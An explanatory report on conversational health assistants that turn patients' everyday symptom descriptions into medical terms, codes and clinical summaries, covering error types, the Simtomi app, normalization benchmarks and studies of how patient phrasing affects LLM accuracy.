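# Health assistants that translate patients' words into medical terms: accuracy, safety and clinicians' trust

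## What the assistants do with a patient's words

A conversational health assistant is software that talks with people about their health, in text or speech. Most now run on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns to interpret and produce language from very large amounts of text. People describe their symptoms in everyday words, and the assistant turns the description into medical terms, a short summary for a doctor or nurse, or advice on how urgently the person needs care, a judgment clinicians call triage. As in translation, the person's meaning can be lost or changed in the process.

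More than 300 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026). That count includes requests such as explaining a lab result, so the number of people describing symptoms is much smaller. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026, found that 34% used chatbots for at least one health purpose, 25% to work out what was causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over, and rises with income and education. In a Gallup survey from late 2025, 59% of adults who had recently turned to AI for health information said they did so to research on their own before seeing a doctor, so the words they bring to the appointment may already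 have passed through an assistant.

### Why patients and clinicians describe the same illness differently

Patients report what an illness feels like and what it stops them doing. Clinicians describe it in order to find a cause and choose a treatment, using distinctions that most people never need to make. Park, He and colleagues (2016), in *Consumers' Use of UMLS Concepts on Social Media*, call the gap between the two widely known. They cite an earlier comparison of health questions on the web, in which the public's questions had more misspelled medical terms and longer background stories than those from professionals. Patients also pick up professional words, however, and use them in their own way. Medical records hold the clinician's view of events, as Cimiano, Brazda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Best practices for the collection and analysis of patient experience data*, and omit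 much of the patient's own account.

Consider an invented patient who types: "I've been dizzy since Tuesday and my chest goes tight on the stairs, but no real pain."

A clinician would first want to know what a patient means by "dizzy." The word can mean vertigo (a false sense that oneself or the room is moving), near-fainting (presyncope), unsteadiness on the feet (disequilibrium) or, for many people, a vaguer lightheadedness. In *How Do Patients and Otolaryngologists Define Dizziness?*, Murphy, Fischer and colleagues asked patients and ear, nose and throat specialists to define the word, using a questionnaire with 20 common descriptors in five groups: imbalance, lightheadedness, motion, vision and pain. An earlier comparison, *A Dizzying Complaint* (2021), found that patients and clinicians both took dizziness to mean imbalance. However, patients more often meant lightheadedness, trouble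 with vision or pain, while clinicians more often meant sensitivity to motion, by 13.8 percentage points.

No single meaning of "dizziness" is common enough to be a safe guess. Among 211 hospital patients in *Dizziness in a tertiary neurological department*, 40.8% had vertigo, 39.8% lightheadedness, 17.1% disequilibrium and 2.4% presyncope.

Doctors have also read too much into the type of dizziness a patient reports. *The Epidemiology of Vertigo, Dizziness, and Unsteadiness and Its Links to Co-Morbidities* describes a scheme from the 1970s, which medical teachers used for decades, in which vertigo pointed to the balance system of the inner ear, presyncope to the heart and circulation, disequilibrium to the nervous system, and anything else to psychiatric or metabolic causes. Later studies found the scheme flawed and potentially dangerous, particularly in emergencies. Patients' choice of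 words is one reason to distrust it. In *Vestibular Patient Journey*, an analysis of a patient registry, only 14.5% of people with benign paroxysmal positional vertigo, an inner-ear condition, chose "vertigo" to describe their symptoms, while 40.3% chose "lightheadedness", which the registry defined as a sensation of near-fainting. An assistant that faithfully translated "lightheadedness" as "presyncope" would have suggested a heart or circulation problem to a doctor using the scheme. Asking patients directly does not fully solve the problem. For *Imprecision in patient reports of dizziness symptom quality* (2007), interviewers asked dizzy patients in two emergency departments four questions in different formats and still got imprecise answers about the type.

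A clinician who writes "vertigo" where the patient said "dizzy" has judged which kind of dizziness it is. The next reader sees that judgment but not the doubt behind it. Clinicians learn to hold back when they lack information, and an LLM may hold back less. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), clinicians and an LLM interviewed simulated psychiatric patients. On average, the clinicians left half of the evaluation fields unclear or not addressed, substantially more than the LLM did. The paper interprets this as clinicians more often declining to judge what the interview had not clearly brought out, while the LLM tended to settle on an answer. The study is small, and some of the gap could come from clinicians asking about fewer things.

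The patient's words about the chest are riskier to translate. An assistant might turn "no real pain" into "denies chest pain", the stock phrase clinicians use to record that a patient answered no when asked. But when the heart muscle gets too little blood, the resulting feeling, angina, is often tightness or pressure. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2021), a digest of the US guideline on chest pain, counts pressure, tightness and discomfort as well as pain, and includes the shoulders, arms, neck, back, upper abdomen and jaw as well as the chest. It also lists shortness of breath and fatigue, and tells people with acute symptoms of this kind to call emergency services immediately. Tightness on the stairs fits the typical pattern of angina, since climbing makes the heart work harder. "Denies chest pain" would accurately record "no real pain" but leave out the tightness,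 the symptom that most needs a doctor's attention.

### From the first sentence to the clinician's screen

Systems differ in how they divide the work, but the sequence is roughly this:

1. The patient speaks or types. The result is a lay description, the symptom in the patient's own everyday words. If the patient speaks, software first has to turn the sound into text.
2. The assistant picks out the symptoms and the details that belong to them. In the example these are dizziness, with a start on Tuesday; chest tightness, with the stairs as its trigger; and pain, which the patient half rules out.
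3. The assistant converts the phrases. It can match each one to the entry with the same meaning in a standard vocabulary, a managed list of medical concepts with codes and synonyms; this matching is called concept normalization. Or it can restate the whole account as the short prose a clinician would write, a clinical rewrite.
4. The assistant asks follow-up questions, the work that clinicians call history-taking. Does the room spin, or do you feel about to faint? When did the tightness start, and does it stop when you rest? The answers then go through steps 2 and 3 in their turn.
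5. The assistant produces a clinical summary for the clinician, advice for the patient, or both. Some add a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms.
6. A clinician reads the summary, ideally with the patient there to correct it.

Someone who consults a general chatbot at home may act on its advice without a clinician reading the exchange. Such a chatbot also tends to combine the steps between the patient's words and the reply. One LLM handles them all, and there may be no record of which meaning of "dizzy" the reply is based on.

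The conversion in step 3 can produce a code for a database or prose for people to read. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a very large US collection of medical vocabularies, gives all terms with the same meaning one identifier, as Park and colleagues explain. A hospital can then find every patient with a given symptom, whatever words each used. But a code cannot record a hedge such as "no real pain", so the software has to choose chest pain, chest tightness or neither. Prose can keep the hedge, or even quote it, but it is harder to check because many wordings of one account can be right, and because an LLM that writes freely can add things nobody said.

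### Omission, fabrication and distortion

If the invented patient writes on a Friday and the assistant asks nothing further, a faithful summary would read something like: "Dizziness since Tuesday, type unclear. Chest tightness on climbing stairs, onset not stated; patient says 'no real pain'." A summary can depart from this in several ways.

| Error | Definition | Example from a faulty summary |
|---|---|---|
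| Omission | Something the patient said that matters and is missing from the output | "Dizziness for three days." The chest tightness has disappeared. |
| Fabrication | Something in the output that the patient never said | "No shortness of breath. No history of heart disease." The patient mentioned neither. |
| Distortion | Something the patient did say, restated with a changed meaning, severity, timing or certainty | "Vertigo and chest tightness since Tuesday." The patient said "dizzy", and gave a date only for the dizziness. |

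One line can contain more than one error. "Denies chest pain" is a distortion because the patient said "no real pain" to qualify the tightness, and this became a flat no. If the summary doesn't mention the chest anywhere else, it also omits the tightness. The timing error in the last row is easy to miss because every word of "chest tightness since Tuesday" can be traced to the original sentence. But chest tightness that began this week calls for a different response from tightness that has come and gone for years.

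Fabricated negatives deserve particular suspicion. A clinician who reads "no shortness of breath" will assume that somebody asked, and may not ask again.

### Simtomi, a system in use

Simtomi, a symptom assistant from the South Korean company Mediark, covers the whole sequence. It began as a city project in Incheon. The city has more than 140,000 foreign residents, and those with little Korean often relied on gestures or poor translations at the doctor's, according to *SIMTOMI*, an entry in the OECD's collection of public-sector innovations. Incheon chose Mediark through a public tender, and the company introduced the app in November 2023. The app now works in 14 languages, and clinics in South Korea, Vietnam and South Africa use it routinely, according to *AI-Powered Symptom Assessment and User Experience* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Four of the paper's eight authors work at Mediark.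 The company says it reaches more than 1,000 hospitals, clinics and pharmacies, according to a profile in the business magazine Hankyung, *Mediark, Developing Digital Healthcare Solutions to Enhance Medical Accessibility and Clinical Efficiency*.

A patient types a few words or picks from suggested terms, and can mark the painful spot on a model of the body. Language software compares the phrase with a multilingual collection of symptom expressions and maps it to a standardized chief complaint, the main reason for the visit. The later questions depend on that complaint. The patient with dizziness and a tight chest has two complaints, so a session that started with dizziness alone would need a later question about the chest.

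A machine-learning model chooses the questions. It estimates the probability of each candidate condition from the patient's symptoms, age and gender, then updates the estimates after each answer and selects the next question. One answer can affect the estimates for many diseases. The questions come from medical textbooks and clinical guidelines, and 30 specialists reviewed them in several stages. Mediark kept the sequence under 20 questions to reduce the effort for patients. At the end, the patient gets a ranked list of possible diseases, with a notice that it is not a diagnosis, and a suggestion of which medical department to visit.

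An LLM then writes the clinical summary from the patient's entries and the chat transcript, turning "pain in the right upper side of the belly" into "RUQ pain". RUQ stands for right upper quadrant, one of the four parts into which clinicians divide the abdomen. The conversion is mild because both phrases give the pain's location without a cause, though the abbreviation will make a doctor think of the gallbladder and the liver. To limit fabrications, the developers kept each summary close to what the patient had entered and refined the conversions through repeated testing.

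In the app's early form, patients carried the summary to the hospital or pharmacy and shared it through a QR code. Clinics with Simtomi-Care, the version for providers, receive it on their own workstations, where the physician can review it and move it into the patient's electronic record. One Korean physician whom Lee and colleagues interviewed thought it probably cut the first consultation by about two minutes. Text questions worked badly for skin complaints, so Mediark added photo uploads. Pharmacists found the full questioning too slow, so the company built them a shorter route for over-the-counter medicines. People now use the pharmacy translation four to five times as often as they use the app for hospital consultations.

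Mediark tested the disease list in-house, on 20 representative cases per specialty with two or three physicians in each department. Excluding pediatrics, the correct diagnosis came first in 62% of cases, in the top three in 76% and in the top five in about 88%. Earlier studies of other symptom checkers put the correct diagnosis first in 34% to 51% of cases, but they used different cases, so the figures are only loosely comparable. Lee and colleagues list outside validation as future work. They do not report how often the summaries, the part that goes into the patient's record, omit, fabricate or distort information.

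## Matching everyday phrases to standard medical terms

Before an assistant can attach a code to a phrase, it has to find the phrase and work out what the patient means by mentioning it. Someone might type "no fever", "I had the same cough last winter" or "my mother has diabetes". Each message contains a medical term, but none reports a symptom the patient has now. The software therefore has to record whether each symptom is present, denied, uncertain, past or someone else's.

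The code for a symptom does not show whether the patient has it. In *COMETA*, Basaldella, Liu and colleagues (2020) linked phrases from Reddit health forums to SNOMED CT, a vocabulary that hospitals use to code patient records. One user wrote about their eyes, "I'm not experiencing cloudiness." The annotators correctly linked "cloudiness" to the concept of hazy vision, because their job was to record what the word refers to. But software that copied the code into a patient's record and dropped the "not" would add a symptom that the patient had denied.

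### Finding symptoms in a conversation

Davis, Durieux and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a benchmarking dataset for symptom detection using large language models*, measured how well LLMs find symptoms in conversations between doctors and patients. They split transcripts of 264 simulated interviews, largely about respiratory illness, into 3,085 short excerpts. Two coders independently marked which of 16 symptoms each excerpt mentioned, and a third person settled disagreements. The coders agreed closely on cough and vomiting, but much less on trouble drinking fluids and poor concentration, which seldom came up. The researchers then gave nine LLMs from OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI the same task, using simple, untuned prompts.

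Precision is the share of a model's reported mentions that are real, and recall is the share of real mentions that the model reports. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). GPT-4.1 did best on the easier question of whether an excerpt mentions any symptom at all, with precision of 0.90, recall of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.88. This is only modestly better than the F1 of 0.81 that a program would reach by answering "yes" every time, since about 68% of the excerpts mention a symptom. Meta's small Llama 3.1 model came close to always answering "yes", with recall of 1.00 and precision of 0.69.

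The models did worse when they had to name the symptom. Recall for shortness of breath was 0.61 to 0.68, so every model missed about a third or more of the mentions. Recall was 0.53 to 0.69 for pain and 0.78 to 0.86 for cough. False alarms were generally rarer than misses. A symptom missed at this stage never reaches the coding step, and the summary omits it unless a later check goes back to the transcript.

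Part of the shortfall probably comes from the test itself. Models of very different sizes scored within a few points of each other on shortness of breath, which suggests that the simple prompt and the coders' rulebook differed on which cases counted. Davis and colleagues reviewed the errors on cough and found that the prompt gave no guidance on borderline cases such as a cold or bringing up sputum. The nine models are also older than those in use now, so their scores are better read as a lower bound on what current models can do.

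The benchmark's labels record whether an excerpt mentions a symptom. Davis and colleagues describe no separate label for symptoms that the patient denies, had in the past or attributes to a relative, so a model could score well and still confuse "I have a cough" with "no cough".

### The vocabularies

SNOMED CT had about 350,000 concepts in the 2019 release that Basaldella and colleagues used. Each concept has a number and one or more labels, so "leg", "lower limb" and "lower extremity" all refer to concept 61685007. SNOMED CT also separates concepts that patients don't distinguish. For example, OpenCodelists, a site that publishes lists of medical codes, has separate entries for "Hand muscle weakness" (298283006) and "Weakness of hand" (299042006), and a patient who says "my hand is weak" could mean either.

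MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, is the international vocabulary for side effects of drugs. Its terms are arranged in five levels, from broad categories down to "lowest level terms" that stay close to the wording of the original report. Version 28.1 has 81,143 active lowest level terms, according to *Team MonoLink at the ALTA Shared Task 2025* (Douglas, 2025).

The UMLS draws on nearly 190 such vocabularies, as Azam, Jiang and Bernard (2026) explain in *Normalizing Health Concepts with Biomedical Embedding and LLMs*. It gives each concept an identifier made up of the letter C and seven digits. For example, "breathlessness" and "shortness of breath" share C0013404. The main file of the 2025 release has about 17 million entries, 10.5 million of them in English.

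SNOMED CT and MedDRA grew out of professional language, while the consumer health vocabulary started from everyday phrases. Since the early 2000s it has linked phrases such as "low blood sugar level" to professional terms such as "hypoglycemia". The UMLS includes this vocabulary, but its last update was in 2011, so it does not contain newer terms such as "long COVID".

No list covers all the ways people describe their bodies, and simple lookup fails much more often on patients' writing than on clinicians'. Azam and colleagues searched the UMLS for exact matches and found the right concept for 68% of 3,144 symptom expressions from hospital records, but for only 24% of 102 phrases from tweets. MetaMap Lite, a matching tool from the US National Library of Medicine, got 12% on the tweets. It tends to match only part of a phrase. For "ache in joint", it returned just the code for "ache".

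### Retrieve and rerank

Most recent systems compare meanings, or at least a numerical stand-in for them. The usual design has two stages, retrieval and reranking, and works like this:

1. Ahead of time, an embedding model turns every term in the vocabulary into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Its training gives terms that occur in similar contexts, or that mean the same thing, vectors that point in similar directions.
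2. The same model turns the patient's phrase into a vector.
3. The software measures how close the phrase is to each term and keeps the nearest ones as candidates, often 20 to a few hundred.
4. A slower and more capable model, now often an LLM, reads the phrase beside the candidates and picks one or puts them in order.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two vectors a and b it is

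cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 on top and 5×5 = 25 below, so their similarity is 0.96. This calculation is fast enough to run against millions of terms, while an LLM would be far too slow.

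The nearest vector is often the wrong one. Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations*, matched signs and symptoms to the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of about 18,000 entries for the features of disease. They made the vectors with BioBERT, a language model specialized for biomedical text. They then gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the 20 nearest candidates and let it choose. In these cases it overruled the vectors:

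| Phrase | Nearest vector | Similarity | LLM's choice | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand weakness | Shoulder weakness | 0.97 | Hand muscle weakness | 0.96 |
| Absent ankle jerks | Absent knee jerk reflex | 0.96 | Absent ankle reflexes | 0.95 |
| Bilateral foot drop | Bilateral clubfoot | 0.94 | Foot drop | 0.93 |
| Lack of speech | Poor speech discrimination | 0.93 | Absent speech development | 0.92 |
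| Pale fundi (the backs of the eyes) | Pale eyelashes | 0.92 | Depigmented fundus | 0.91 |
| Disinhibition | Inactivity | 0.89 | Social disinhibition | 0.88 |

"Hand weakness" and "shoulder weakness" share a word, and their other words both name parts of the arm. BioBERT learned from the contexts in which words appear, and "hand" and "shoulder" appear in similar contexts in medical writing. It was not trained to recognise synonyms. SapBERT, a later model that several of the systems below use, learned from millions of pairs of synonyms in the UMLS to represent equivalent terms as similar and other terms as different.

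A cutoff on the score would not have caught the errors. A cutoff of 0.95, for example, would accept the wrong match "shoulder weakness" (0.97) and reject the correct match "depigmented fundus" (0.91).

Choosing the candidate with the nearest BioBERT vector gave the correct match for 69% of 1,820 terms. Given the 20 nearest candidates to choose from, GPT-4o was correct 85% of the time and GPT-3.5-Turbo 88%. Offering more than 20 candidates did not improve accuracy further. People can also choose the match. In *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping*, software retrieves the 20 closest concepts, and human coders can work from that list.

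Some of the LLM's choices are also questionable. "Absent speech development" suits a child who never learned to talk, but not an adult who lost speech after a stroke, and "foot drop" omits that both feet are affected. The terms were also easier to match than what patients would type. They came from summaries of genetic diseases in professional language, and a domain expert had first removed 203 that were vague, ambiguous or wordy, as patients' descriptions often are.

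### Scores on patients' own writing

Researchers usually report accuracy at 1, the share of phrases for which the system ranks the correct entry first. Accuracy at 5 is the share for which the correct entry is in the top five, which matters if a person will choose from a shortlist. If the assistant acts on its own first choice, accuracy at 1 is the relevant measure.

COMETA was the first large test on patients' own words across many kinds of illness. Basaldella and colleagues collected discussions from 68 health forums on Reddit, and two annotators with doctorates linked 20,015 mentions to SNOMED CT. Independent assessors gave full marks to 93.5% of a sample of 1,000 links. The best system of 2020 combined a dictionary of known phrases, spelling comparison and neural vectors. It ranked the right concept first for 79% of phrases when its training data had included the concept, and for 57%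 when it had not. On those unseen concepts, accuracy was 36% with vectors alone and 53% with spelling comparison alone. cTAKES, a program for reading clinical notes that predates neural methods, got about half of the Reddit phrases right, although it had scored 95.7% on hospital records in an earlier test.

Some of the answers COMETA treats as correct differ greatly from what the person wrote. It codes "up all night cleaning" as obsessive compulsive disorder. The poster's discussion may have justified that, but a clinician who heard the phrase from a new patient would want to ask much more before recording the diagnosis. Another poster's stomach had become "bloated and pissed off", and an annotator coded "pissed off" as "Feeling angry". Both assessors marked this as wrong, but neither could find a better concept.

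Another widely used set of phrases comes from AskaPatient, a forum where people describe the effects of their medicines. The older collection from the forum, CADEC, covers posts about the painkiller diclofenac and the cholesterol drug Lipitor. *Overview of the 2025 ALTA Shared Task* (Mollá, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition of the Australasian Language Technology Association (ALTA) in which the organisers marked a phrase in a post and teams had to find the matching MedDRA term. For example, one Lipitor user reported being unable to remember whether they had done something or where they had put things, and the correct term was "Memory impairment".

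Teams built their systems on CADEC. For the final test the organizers labeled new posts and kept only phrases whose wording differed from CADEC and from MedDRA's own terms. About 72% of the correct terms in the final test had never appeared in the training or development data, against 16% in the development phase. Scores fell hard:

| System | Accuracy at 1, development | Accuracy at 1, final test | Accuracy at 5, final test |
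|---|---|---|---|
| MonoLink (joint winner) | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| NoviceTrio (joint winner) | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| SapBERT vectors, no further training | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| trungkiet93 (best in development) | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Word matching | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The final test had only 83 phrases. The winner matched 33 correctly and the untrained SapBERT baseline matched 27, a difference that is not statistically significant. Mollá and colleagues suspect that teams had tuned their systems to terms they had already seen. They also note that some teams used LLMs whose original training may have included CADEC and its answers. The development scores near 0.80 are therefore a poor guide to how a system would handle phrases that nobody has labeled before. The final scores may also be slightly too high, because the human annotators worked from suggestions produced by similar programs,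 including SapBERT.

Douglas, who built MonoLink alone, also found mistakes in the older labels. "General weakness in my calves" was labelled "Flatulence", and "mood swings" was labelled "Pain in fingers". Douglas corrected 99 of these mistakes before training.

In MonoLink, four retrieval programs each propose up to 100 concepts, a second model scores them, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks those that remain using MedDRA's own rules for choosing terms. On a difficult set of phrases that Douglas compiled for development, the right concept was among the candidates 93.8% of the time, so finding it is mostly solved and the difficulty is ranking it first. The University of Melbourne team behind NoviceTrio saw the same pattern. In Naskar, Chen and colleagues (2025), *A Hybrid System for Comprehensive and Consistent Automated MedDRA Coding*, accuracy at 1 rose from 0.19 to 0.29 and then to 0.35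 as commercial LLMs reordered the shortlist twice.

Many of the candidate terms are nearly the same. Naskar and colleagues had trouble choosing between "Night sweats" and "Night sweat", which are separate MedDRA entries. In one of Douglas's examples, six of the top ten terms were variants of urinary retention. A doctor would not care which variant the software chose, so an accuracy of 0.40 makes the software look more dangerous to patients than it is. It is unclear how many of the misses were this harmless. Douglas concludes that the system drafts a reliable shortlist but still needs a person to oversee the choice.

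At a workshop in March 2026, Azam and colleagues reported much higher scores on tweets about COVID-19. Their system first asks an LLM for the standard medical name of a phrase, such as "dyspnea" for "fought for breath", and then uses SapBERT vectors to find the nearest UMLS term and its identifier. Depending on the LLM, the system ranked the right concept first for 88% to 98% of the 102 phrases.

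However, the test was narrow. Every phrase described either fever or difficulty breathing, so only two codes were ever correct, whereas the ALTA phrases needed 74. The researchers also left out all 54 of their phrases about losing taste or smell, because their scheme allows only one code per phrase and "taste and/or smell" needs two. The result does show that LLMs handle figurative language well when the underlying symptom is common. For example, they recognized "breathing has become a full-time job" as a medical complaint, which a dictionary lookup would miss.

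There are still few tests or systems for the words that patients give directly to a health service. In *An Agentic Approach to Phenotype Mapping from Rare Disease Surveys*, Di, Vaughn and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first system built specifically to map patients' survey answers about rare diseases to a standard vocabulary. Unlike a system that reads forum posts, an assistant can ask its users what they meant, which could help.

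### Why an LLM gets the code wrong

An LLM can also supply a code directly when asked, without vectors or a list of candidates, but this is less reliable than it looks. An LLM writes by repeatedly adding text that is likely to come next. That works well for names, because "diminished reflexes" and "hyporeflexia" appear in the same kinds of writing. But the identifier for hyporeflexia in the Human Phenotype Ontology is HP:0001265, and those digits have no connection to reflexes. Unless the name and number appeared together often enough in its training data, the model will produce digits that only look right. They may belong to another concept or to none, because ordinary text generation includes no step that looks the number up.

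Without candidates to choose from, GPT-4o gave the correct term and identifier for 62% of the 1,820 terms tested by Hier and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo for 51%, and GPT-4o mini for 12%. In most errors, the name was right or nearly right but the identifier belonged to another concept. GPT-4o mini was the best model in the study by Azam and colleagues, at 98%, where it had to supply only the name and SapBERT found the identifier. The two studies used different phrases and vocabularies, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that the model's weakness is with identifiers. Azam and colleagues suggest that LLMs may have seen little of the UMLS in training because its license restricts sharing.

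A real code for the wrong condition is a more dangerous error than a code that does not exist. Any database will reject a nonexistent code, but the wrong code passes every format check, and a clinician who sees only the number has no way to notice the mistake.

Researchers at Columbia University designed Medical Concept Mapping (MCM), a system in which the LLM does not choose the codes, and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2026. According to Columbia University's *Beyond the Guesswork*, MCM first determines whether a phrase needs clarifying. If it does, an LLM clarifies it using the surrounding text, and a check tests whether the meaning has stayed the same. Symbolic matching then assigns the concept by using fixed rules to compare the wording with terms in the UMLS. Because the code comes from the UMLS, it cannot be invented. A reviewer can also inspect each step to see where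 a mistake occurred.

The meaning of a medical abbreviation can depend on its context. In a doctor's note, "RA" can mean rheumatoid arthritis, the right atrium of the heart or the renal artery. "CJS" can mean Curry-Jones syndrome, a genetic condition, or Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a degenerative brain disease. In one case where it meant Curry-Jones syndrome, some older systems returned unrelated conditions such as prostate cancer. MCM used the context to expand the abbreviation, checked the expansion and found the right entry.

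MCM's measured gain is largest for abbreviations of concepts that were absent from the training data. It ranked the right concept first 36.3% of the time, against 11.5% for KrissBERT, a retrieve-and-rerank system that, according to *AutoPCR*, learned from the contexts in which concepts appear in research papers. MCM was still wrong nearly two times in three. The test collection, MedMentions, consists of more than 4,000 abstracts of published research, according to *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT*, so the gain on patients' writing could be larger or smaller.

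Patients use fewer clinical abbreviations than doctors and more everyday words like "dizzy", so the most important part of MCM for patients' text would be its check on meaning. If an LLM changed "dizzy" to "vertigo", a strict check should reject the change because the patient had not mentioned spinning. The system would then have to use the general concept of dizziness. When the patient has typed only one sentence, there is too little context to tell whether they mean vertigo, and the only way to find out is to ask them.

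### What a correct code leaves out

Even a perfect match loses information. One tweet that Azam and colleagues tested mentions a "temp between 37.3–37.8" and another a temperature "still crazy at 39.4" (both in °C). The correct code for both is fever, so a clinician who saw only the codes could not tell the first person, whose temperature is barely above normal, from the second, who is plainly ill.

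An LLM can lose points for keeping such detail. For the milder temperature, one answer was "subfebrile" (slightly raised), which is arguably the better description but did not match the official code. Another answer added detail by translating "temp that won't come down" as "refractory fever", which suggests that a fever has resisted treatment, though the phrase does not say that the person had taken anything.

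Matching phrases to codes also loses any doubt the patient expressed. For the invented patient with dizziness and a tight chest, the codes would leave out "no real pain", the mention of stairs and the day the dizziness began.

Record systems can store some of the detail a code leaves out, such as severity, date of onset, or whether a finding is confirmed, in separate fields. These fields help only if the software that found the symptom also captured the detail, which Davis and colleagues did not test. The patient's own words can be stored without interpretation. If the record shows "my chest goes tight on the stairs, but no real pain" next to the code, the clinician can see what the code left out and notice when the code is wrong.

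## Rewriting a patient's account in clinical language

A clinical rewrite can keep details that a code leaves out, but it can also change them. For example, the invented patient's "my chest goes tight on the stairs" might become "exertional chest tightness". "Exertional" means brought on by physical effort, and most clinicians would use it here. It is still an inference, because someone who feels dizzy might tense up on the stairs for fear of falling.

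Rewriting involves many small decisions like this about what to keep, drop or translate, and they are hard to grade. In the 2026 ArchEHR-QA competition, teams condensed a patient's rambling message into one clinician-style question of at most 15 words, which software could then try to answer from the patient's health record. In one entry, *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), LLMs drafted several versions and the software kept the one most like the clinicians' questions. The winning system, described in *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), prompted an LLM to act as a clinical administrative assistant and cut the emotional and wordy parts. It scored 31.2 overall, and the next team scored 30.8.

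BERTScore, one component of the winning team's score, compares the word vectors of a question with those of a clinician's version. Vectors of this kind put "hand weakness" closer to "shoulder weakness" than to the correct term, and a good question in different words can score poorly. The team's BERTScore of 46.8 therefore does not prove, as the team claims, that its short questions kept the patients' meaning. The scores also do not measure how often a short question left out something the patient needed answered.

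A clinician may read the rewrite instead of the patient's message, and the assistant's own LLM may also use it in place of the message when ranking possible diagnoses or judging urgency. A rewrite can therefore change the LLM's conclusions as well as the clinician's impression.

### Early tests on lay wording

In 2024 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tested whether LLMs could recognize 63 genetic conditions from lists of three to five symptoms. They then replaced medical terms with everyday ones, so that "macrocephaly" became "a big head". NIH's *Leading AI models struggle to identify genetic conditions from patient-written descriptions* (2024) reports that accuracy fell overall. But the journal paper, *Evaluating large language models on medical, lay language, and self-reported descriptions* (2024), reports that only three of 11 LLMs did significantly worse with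 lay wording. The best, GPT-4, scored 89% to 90%.

The models did much worse on real patients' accounts. The researchers asked patients at the NIH's hospital to describe their own conditions in anything from a sentence to a few paragraphs. The best model identified 21% of the conditions and the worst about 1%. Many of these patients had extremely rare diseases, which would explain some of the poor results. Accuracy improved when the researchers wrote standardized questions about the same diseases, so the patients' phrasing probably explains some of the failure too. However, the researchers knew the diagnosis when they wrote those questions, which may have affected the facts they included. To separate the effect of phrasing from the effect of the facts, a study would have to test the same case told in different ways.

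### One case in three voices

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, built such a test from 1,000 cases in MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions for the US medical licensing exam. A Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, retold each case in three voices:

- **Clinical:** a third-person account in medical language.
- **Socioeconomic:** the patient's own account, full of worries about money and work.
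- **Cultural:** the patient's own account, with references to family and tradition and metaphors for bodily feelings.

A second program compared each retelling with the original, and the researchers regenerated any that left out a fact. Three physicians then checked 300 of the 3,000 retellings and found no missing or altered facts.

Singh and colleagues gave the retellings to 12 open models, which anyone can download and run. The models had 3 billion to 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and two were specially trained for medicine. On average, the 12 models answered 63.5% of questions correctly in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% in the cultural voice. They got an average of 46.2% of answers wrong in the two patient voices, compared with 36.5% in the clinical voice, which is 26% more errors on the same facts.

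All 12 models did worse on both patient voices than on the clinical voice. Larger models were generally more accurate, but the gap between voices did not shrink with size. Medical training did not prevent the gap either. MedGemma, a medical model, had the second-largest gap when Singh and colleagues compared the clinical voice with each model's weaker patient voice.

In one case, a 53-year-old shopkeeper has for eight months been irritable, rude to customers, muddled about money and unable to find words. The correct answer is Pick's disease (frontotemporal dementia), which often begins with changes in behavior and language. One wrong option is Lewy body dementia, and visual hallucinations are a hallmark of that disease. In the clinical voice, the man denies hallucinations, while in the cultural voice he tells the doctor, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there."

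Eight of 11 models chose Pick's disease when given the clinical voice. (The twelfth model, OpenBioLLM, is missing from this and several later counts for reasons given below.) When given the cultural voice, only two did, and eight chose Lewy body dementia. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models treated the metaphor as a symptom.

The metaphor cannot be the whole explanation, because eight models again chose Lewy body dementia in the socioeconomic version of the case. There the man mentions no phantoms or spirits and says, "I ain't seeing things." The software that wrote this version had also pasted the whole original exam case at the end, including its statement that the man had no history of hallucinations. A single case is not enough to determine what else in the patient accounts misled the models.

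### How much of the gap is due to the voice

The patient accounts differ from the clinical ones in length and content as well as style. They average 261 and 301 words, compared with 117 for the clinical accounts. About half don't state the patient's age, and most add medically relevant detail, such as a home remedy, that was not in the original case.

Singh and colleagues checked these differences one by one. The gap was about the same regardless of how long the accounts were or how much detail had been added. Missing ages explained a little of the gap, which was 8.5 percentage points where both patient accounts gave the age and 9.6 overall. It was 6.5 points in the 106 cases that also had almost no added detail. In another 84 cases, the socioeconomic account happened to include the full original text, as in the dementia example, and the gap was still 6.8 points.

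Singh and colleagues could not rule out two other causes. They generated the clinical voice at a temperature of 0.25 and the patient voices at 0.90. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is, so the patient accounts may be stranger or messier for reasons unrelated to voice. The clinical accounts are also in the third person, while the patient accounts are mostly in the first. The researchers therefore claim only that the models are sensitive to these particular retellings.

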